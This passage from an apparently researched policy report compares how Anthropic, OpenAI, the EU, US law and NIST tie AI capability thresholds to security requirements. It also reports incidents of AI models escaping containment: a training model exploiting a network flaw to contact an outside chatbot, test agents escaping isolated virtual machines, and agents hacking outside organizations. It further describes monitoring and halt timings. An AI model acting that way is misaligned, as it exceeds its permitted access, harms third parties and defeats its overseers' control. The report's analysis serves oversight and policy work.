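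A developer reaches that threshold if its models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one, so models that normally improve by a factor of g in a year would have to improve by g². In Anthropic's example, a ninefold improvement would become an 81-fold one.

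The definition depends on what counts as normal. In version 3.0, Anthropic used the average rate from 2018 to 2024. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the comparison is with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds another comparison, with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help. If G is the improvement in a year, the condition is now

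G ≥ max(g_expected, g_fastest)²

Under version 3.1, steady progress could have crossed the threshold if AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says it never wanted to count this case, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

Anthropic has good reasons for these changes, but they make the threshold hard for outsiders to apply. Outsiders would have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, using data that only Anthropic has. NIST's definitions of low, moderate and high impact are also vague, but they have not changed since 2004.

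### The November 2026 decision

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since only the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research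 is heading.

Under version 3.4, the decision did not oblige Anthropic to reach a higher security level.

| Measure | Status under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Security at roughly SL4 | Recommended for the industry |
| Protection from insiders with the greatest access | Recommended for the industry |
| Ambitious research on security | Anthropic's plan, with projects under way since April 2026 |
| Central logs of AI development, searched for security threats and suspicious behavior | Anthropic's plan |
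| Internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than outside hackers do | Anthropic's plan, with a related goal completed in October 2026 |
| External review of its risk reports | Anthropic's plan, but mandatory only under certain conditions |

Anthropic had therefore started the security research and finished a version of the jailbreak testing before it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had set the testing goal in February, with a deadline of January 2027. The roadmap's goals are public targets that Anthropic grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments".

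An external review is mandatory when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross it, so it is unclear whether the November decision made a review mandatory.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it promises to match their overall level of protection. Both conditions are hard to meet when several leading developers are close in capability, so these promises probably didn't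 require SL4 either.

Under version 2.2, a model that reached AI R&D-5 would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic expected to protect against theft by states. The old and new thresholds differ, so the same evidence might not have met both. Version 2.2 also had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Still, the old policy would have required Anthropic either to reach ASL-4 or to justify using the escape clause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can declare the threshold met and keep its existing level of security, which was rated at or just below SL3 in reviews reported by the Financial Times.

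### Flexibility and outside checks

Williams and Freund say the rewrite weakened Anthropic's future security commitments, because protection at SL4 is now only a recommendation. They also think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer openness about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their first reaction to the update was negative, but they came to see it more favorably. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and now explains more of its reasoning, including about models it uses only internally.

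The November decision offers some support for this view. If demanding requirements discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a threshold had been reached, removing them should make it more willing to do so, and it did make such a declaration. The drawback is that the declaration now commits Anthropic to much less.

The objection that lists are rigid is only partly convincing, since Anthropic could have started from RAND's SL4 measures and explained each departure, as federal agencies do with a baseline. It would still have had to guess which measures will work against future attackers. Agencies mostly avoid this problem because their baselines are for familiar kinds of systems. But even an outdated list with explanations would give outsiders something to compare with the company's actual security.

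Precise rules make failures easier to identify. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, a delay it could identify only because its policy specified an interval. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic concluded that its rules should be more flexible. But there is no comparable way to tell whether an argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

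For now, Anthropic mostly decides this itself. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks other developers are already creating. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. ASL-3 had similarly included an expected share of employees working on security.

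The reports have already revealed one serious lapse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic lowered a verdict it had given in its February report. Version 3 requires the company to report such departures, so in this case the requirement worked, but readers of the February report could not have known that its verdict was too favorable.

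Outside reviewers can catch some of these problems, depending on their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November review and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Both reviews were about risks from the models themselves, and neither audited Anthropic's security against RAND's scale.

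Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must discuss in the report whether it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended protections. It will therefore have to address how its security compares with SL4, even though it has not committed to reaching that level.

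## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. The security requirements for High are the same for every danger, and OpenAI's policy does not define the requirements for Critical.

That policy still appears to be version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying version 2's thresholds in September. It published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, while OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

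### Three tracked categories

OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible path from it to harm. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Everything OpenAI tracks would therefore fall within the top federal impact level.

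Three categories currently meet the criteria.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against fairly well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
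| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing danger and as Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. The two thresholds differ mainly in how new the threat is, whereas federal impact levels rise with the size of the harm.

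OpenAI is also studying five areas that don't yet meet its criteria for tracked categories, including nuclear and radiological weapons. It stopped tracking these weapons partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. If a model became dangerous in this area, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it has set no threshold or security standard for doing so.

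### What High and Critical require

OpenAI requires security practices while a High model is still in development, but most deployment safeguards are due only before release. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to the public. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only the security practices.

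At the Critical level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of AI companies' policies.

### The High security standard

OpenAI lists the practices it requires for High models in an appendix to the framework.

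| Area | Required practices |
|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Identify outside and inside adversaries and their possible routes to a model; update the analysis regularly; test the resulting controls and report to company leaders |
| Layered defenses | Combine physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption; check each user and device instead of trusting anyone already inside the network; use hardware-backed security |
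| Access | Limit access to what each job needs; separate duties; require multi-factor authentication and managed devices; log and review access |
| Development and suppliers | Analyze code automatically; hold security reviews and penetration tests; authorize, document and test every change, and be able to reverse it; have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure; vet suppliers and software libraries |
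| Daily operations | Monitor logs continuously, with staff on call at all hours; fix known flaws; simulate attacks; encourage outsiders to report weaknesses |
| Audits and oversight | Have outside auditors check the controls regularly; share findings internally and publish summaries; have managers oversee the program |

Many of these controls have counterparts in NIST's catalog, but OpenAI sets few measurable requirements. It doesn't specify how many layers of defense it needs or how often it should be audited. Access to a model "may require additional approvals", so the framework doesn't require a second person to approve access to the weights.

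OpenAI says its practices align with standards such as NIST's catalog, FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It doesn't specify a NIST baseline or a FedRAMP class. This description would fit a company that aligned with either the low baseline or the much longer high one.

OpenAI promises protection from "external and internal adversaries" but also doesn't specify how capable they are, so a reader can't match the High standard to one of RAND's security levels. The standard does cover insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded insiders with access to the weights.

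The list covers the confidentiality of models and parts of their integrity, since controlled changes make tampering harder and let staff undo it. It covers availability much less. OpenAI requires a way to reverse changes, but the list does not include backups or plans for keeping essential systems running during an attack.

### A high-water mark across dangers

The framework refers to the same appendix for all three categories at High, so a model that reaches High only in biology needs the same security practices as one that reaches High in all three. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, gives the same interpretation.

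Let k(c) be a model's level in category c, where below High < High < Critical. The level that determines its security is

S = max { k(biology and chemistry), k(cybersecurity), k(self-improvement) }

OpenAI's approach works like a high-water mark, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. As long as no category is Critical, a model that is High in one of the three categories requires the same list of practices as a model that is High in two or all three.

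The federal high-water mark combines ratings for the three security objectives. OpenAI's rule combines three kinds of harm that a model might cause and doesn't rate the objectives. A developer could therefore keep OpenAI's rule and still rate each objective separately when choosing controls.

As with Google's thresholds, taking the maximum makes sense because one set of weights contains all of a model's capabilities. The weakness is that the High standard is the same across capabilities even though the reasons for it differ. In biology, the danger is that terrorists will use the model. In self-improvement, OpenAI wants security at High partly because it needs to make progress on large investments before a model reaches Critical. The likely thieves also differ, because a rival company or a state would probably be more interested than a terrorist in a model that speeds up AI research. Google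 DeepMind, by contrast, recommends different security levels for different capabilities.

Models under the same standard can still receive different protection. For each deployment, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report that lists how severe harm could occur, matches each possibility to security controls and other safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also went beyond the uniform standard by reserving its strictest security for its Astra models and all cyber-related work. A model that was High only in biology would not automatically need that protection.

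### Who decides what is enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

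The framework assigns responsibility with a clarity that GovAI's reviewer found lacking at Google. But everyone who judges whether security is sufficient works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Outside auditors must check the security controls but have no say in whether a model can go ahead.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind this process. OpenAI says the team still exists.

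OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the missing safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition, which Google's policy lacks, keeps two developers from each citing the other's weak security to justify weakening its own.

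### From High to Critical

OpenAI prepared for the High level before it was sure its models had reached it. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, the company described plans for more safeguards, testing and security. By December 2025, it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as saying it relies on access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-threat program.

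In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the designation. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. These examples don't directly establish that Astra could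 attack "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, so OpenAI had to use judgment and chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It had paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, and suspended Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued.

Whether this satisfied the rule on halting depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it specified one by setting stricter requirements for Astra in August, since the framework doesn't say the standard has to be public. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it designated Astra under version 2 while the revision was unfinished. Outsiders therefore had no Critical standard to check the company's actions against.

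### Security measures for Astra

OpenAI published some of the measures. It strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights, cut unnecessary access privileges, and isolated risky work so that a compromised system would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

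OpenAI's monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or tests, and whenever Astra is used with tools. A rule based on capability works only if the developer judges capability correctly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into another company's systems in July, and so was not monitoring it.

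Most of the published measures are meant to contain a model or prevent its misuse. OpenAI says it must guard against severe cyber harm both from malicious users of Astra and from unauthorized actions by the model itself. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

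*Path to Astra* does not list theft of the weights as a third route or report comparable results for weight security, although a thief could get around both sets of safeguards. Isolating networks helps to prevent theft as well as contain the model, but a spy or a disloyal employee may have ways to reach the weights that the model doesn't. OpenAI's rating in the security reviews reported by the Financial Times suggests that this omission matters.

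### Different protections at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's protections change as a model moves from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
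| Internal deployment | Everyday work by employees, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, plus classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Its capability level may stay the same across stages, but OpenAI adjusts the protections as the model's access changes. This approach is closer to the federal method than the High standard is, because federal agencies rate a particular system and the information it holds. However, OpenAI doesn't separately rate the harm from losing confidentiality, integrity or availability at each stage.

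OpenAI has had failures at the research stage since it tightened its security. On September 20, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

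OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system doesn't shorten the time staff need to reach that decision. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* disclosed that the company's test agents had found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks.

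OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI is working on a framework for this. If the documents also covered theft and tampering, and explained each departure from a published set of controls, they could do for a Critical model much of what a tailoring record does for a federal system.

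## What laws and government orders require

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own security rules and can change them, as Anthropic did shortly before it had to meet its ASL-3 standard. Governments have begun to add rules that developers can't change on their own. The EU has a code of practice for developers of the most capable models. In the US, Congress has told the Defense Department to set security requirements for the AI it buys, and President Trump has ordered agencies to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. California requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights.

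| | What triggers the duty | How it describes the security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU | Attackers that the developer names, plus a common list of measures | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Section 1513 | A Defense Department contract | A framework that the department has to write | Probably the department's contractor certification program |
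| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | Protection for models during government review | Several agencies, for developers that take part |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training, and revenue | Whatever practices the developer publishes | The state's attorney general |

### Capability tiers in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do harm on a very large scale. Under the act as passed in 2024, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how developers can meet these duties, which include protecting the model from theft. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the act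 in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

Computing power decides whether the duties apply at all. After that, the Code relies on capability thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. Each developer writes its own tiers for at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
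- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and each danger needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must outline the safeguards and security measures each tier will require. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which should give its security team some warning.

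A developer that signs may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and reassess the risks. This is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, under which the company declared a threshold met and kept its existing security. However, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

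### Naming the attackers

The developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security measures should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will likely be able to do later.

RAND and Samwald and colleagues both define security by the attacker, but only RAND grades attackers by skill, time and money. RAND puts a hobbyist and a well-funded criminal group two classes apart, although both are non-state outsiders. State attackers belong in the goal only if the developer expects them.

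Existing company policies fit this wording to different degrees. Google's Security Level 2+ targets almost exactly the two groups that every goal must include. OpenAI's less specific promise to guard against outsiders and insiders probably fits as well. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left out insiders with access to the weights. It would be hard for a developer to argue that naming only insiders without that access satisfies the Code, because the listed measures include background checks on people who can read or alter the weights.

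A model is exempt from all the security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for tampering, because an intruder could still alter the exempt model and harm the people who rely on it. The commitments also end once a developer publishes the weights, even if the developer keeps running its own copy. A federal agency would still have to protect such a copy from tampering and loss.

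### The list of measures

The developer must then choose measures that meet its goal, including those in an appendix to the Code. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one measure for each objective.

| Group | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor authentication, email filters, prompt software updates |
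| Protection of unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Interfaces that reach the weights | 4 | Explicit approval for each person and program, with a check at least every six months; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out, checks of training data for tampering |
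| Assurance | 7 | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity, a team that responds to intrusions |

The appendix works like a short federal baseline. NIST's low baseline is about six times as long, though many of its items are narrower. A bigger difference is that NIST has three baselines and the Code has only one list, so a developer whose model reaches a higher tier must work out for itself what else its Security Goal requires.

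The measures are also less specific than RAND's. Both sets call for limits on outgoing data, for example, but only RAND suggests figures. Several measures apply only "as appropriate", including simulated attacks and hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs.

A developer may depart from a listed measure, perhaps because its computers are set up differently, but it must then use another that achieves the same objective. This closely resembles a federal compensating control. The developer can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so it doesn't need all of them on the first day of training.

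Most of the list protects confidentiality. Only one objective deals specifically with sabotage of a model's training or use, and its measure is to check the training data. That check would not reveal an intruder who altered the finished weights directly. The list does not address keeping essential systems, such as the software that monitors a model for misuse, running during an attack. The closest it comes to protecting availability is requiring the team that handles intrusions to manage recovery as well.

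### What the AI Office sees

Developers that sign must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send a report describing the Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. The report must cover how closely the measures match outside guidance, and Samwald and colleagues give RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance. If a developer replaces a listed measure, it must explain why the substitute is good enough.

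The AI Office therefore gets a record like the one federal agencies keep when they tailor a baseline. Google's framework doesn't require such a record for security. The developer must also assess its framework at least once a year after release and note any failures to follow it.

The Code is weaker on outside testing. Developers must give the AI Office any independent security reviews they have, as far as confidentiality allows, but they need to commission such reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. A company confident in its own security staff could therefore give the AI Office only its own account of its security.

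The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can expect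 a second one and then a fine.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Under the Code, security measures apply throughout a model's life and must guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers such escapes.

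### Section 1513 and the AI the Pentagon buys

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) takes an approach closer to the federal method. It became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must then make contractors follow the framework if they develop, deploy, store or host such AI for the department.

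Section 1513 imposes obligations only through defense contracts, so they apply to a contractor that supplies a modest scheduling tool but not to a developer that has an extremely dangerous model and no defense business.

Once a contract exists, the law covers the AI system itself, the source code, the model weights, the data, the details of the methods and algorithms, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. This includes the research insights for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate scale, and the evaluation software, which the developers' own security standards rarely treat as something to protect.

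The required security must be proportional to the risk that theft of the technology or tampering with it would pose to national security or foreign policy. This is essentially a federal impact rating for confidentiality and integrity. Congress listed insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft among the dangers the framework must address. It did not list loss of service, although a commander who relies on an AI system might suffer more from an outage than from a leak.

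Congress also requires the department to use risk assessments and threat reports to give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems that may interest attackers most. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

That phrase points toward an existing baseline but doesn't specify which one. CNSS's tables would be an obvious source for the framework's top level, but their controls depend on a system's three ratings, which the department would still have to choose. Congress also left the department to decide which capabilities put a model at that level.

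### Certification, tailoring and cost

Congress wants the department to use existing rules as far as possible, including NIST's publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department uses CMMC to check its contractors' security. The program has three levels, with checks ranging from self-assessment at the lowest to government assessment at the highest.

Building on CMMC would give the framework an existing system of checks, which RAND's benchmarks lack. But CMMC protects government information that contractors hold, such as unclassified technical drawings. A commercial model's weights belong to the developer and may contain no government information, so the department would need to extend both the program's scope and its list of requirements.

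The department must also tailor the requirements narrowly to each technology and to what the contractor does with it. For example, a company that only stores weights might need strong encryption and physical security but few rules about training data. Any extra requirements for the most attractive targets should, as far as feasible, suit all of the department's software, with some parts specific to highly capable AI.

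The downsides of security requirements carry more weight here than in NIST's tailoring. Congress told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefit, much as Google does when it recommends security levels. The most capable models could therefore end up with weaker requirements than their potential harm justifies, because delaying them has the greatest drawbacks. Congress partly guards against this by asking for transparent analysis of the trade-offs.

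In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to favor speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and suggest that Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis.

For now, section 1513 only instructs the department to write a baseline, and it sets no deadline for the framework. The department had to give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026, but the law doesn't require it to publish the update, so progress is hard to see from outside. In July, Basumallik and colleagues were still discussing the framework as something to watch for.

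### A classified threshold for hacking ability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US agency for electronic spying and code-making, makes the decision after consulting other officials.

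This is the only capability threshold here that someone other than the developer sets and applies. The drawback is secrecy. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that developers can't see or contest the benchmark. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its next model is to the threshold. That would make it hard to prepare stronger security in advance, as Google tries to do with its early alerts.

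A developer can't opt out of the designation, but the steps after it are voluntary. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for developing or releasing models.

The only security requirements in this part of the order apply to government access. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and seem mainly intended to protect the developer's model while officials examine it. Nothing in the published text requires a developer to strengthen the security of its own servers when the NSA designates its model. The designation therefore leads mainly to early government access.

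The agencies' framework for this access could contain more, but the administration has not published it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed at White House meetings, gives the fullest account. According to these people, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Axios doesn't state whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, designation would impose some security duties on participating companies, though perhaps only for 30 days.

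Thirty days is short compared with the period in which someone might steal the model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions close to public release, so the weights would have existed for some time before the review and would still be worth stealing after it ended.

Companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finalized the framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

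That description goes beyond the order's wording, but companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

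A separate presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, is more relevant to protecting model weights. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. Such help could matter a great deal to a developer trying to reach SL5, but the memorandum does not set a security level that developers must meet.

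### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, the measures it takes in response, and its cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights, which covers both integrity and confidentiality. The state doesn't prescribe any practices or name the attackers they should stop, and developers can redact details to protect their security or trade secrets. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise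 one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, which suggests that one document could serve for both.

### The closest match

The EU Code comes closest to linking a capability trigger to a defined security baseline. It requires measurable capability tiers, lists security measures that a regulator can ask about, and lets developers substitute other measures if they justify them. Section 1513 may eventually provide a stricter baseline, but its duties apply only under a contract. The NSA's designation has no published baseline.

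The Code does not specify how strong protection must be for a given capability. Each developer defines its own tiers and chooses how skilled an attacker to prepare for, and the list of measures is the same whether a model has just reached the first tier or the last. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the Code while one prepares for ordinary criminals and the other for a foreign intelligence service. The AI Office will see this difference in their reports, but the Code contains no common standard for deciding which company is right.

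## AI requirements written as changes to federal baselines

An overlay is a published set of changes to a security baseline. An AI developer could use one to start from controls that federal agencies already follow and write down only what it must do differently for AI. NIST is preparing a series of overlays for organizations that use or develop AI. Separately, a nonprofit task force has drafted one for frontier developers that want to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

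### How an overlay changes a baseline

A group that writes an overlay can start from one of the three baselines or choose its controls from scratch, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*.

Let B be the baseline, R the controls that the group removes, and A the controls that it adds from the rest of the catalog. The new set is

(B \ R) ∪ A

where B \ R means B without the controls in R. The group can also modify a control, add advice for a particular technology, or fill in blanks such as how often to run a test, as NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains.

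NIST has finished an overlay for high-performance computing, the supercomputers that run large simulations and train some AI models. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts from the moderate baseline and adds one control from outside it. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026) adjusts 60 controls and leaves most of the others unchanged. Four examples from the draft show the range of changes.

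| Control | What it normally does | Change for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| AC-10, concurrent sessions | Limits how many sessions a user can have open at once | Added to the baseline, but with room for higher limits |
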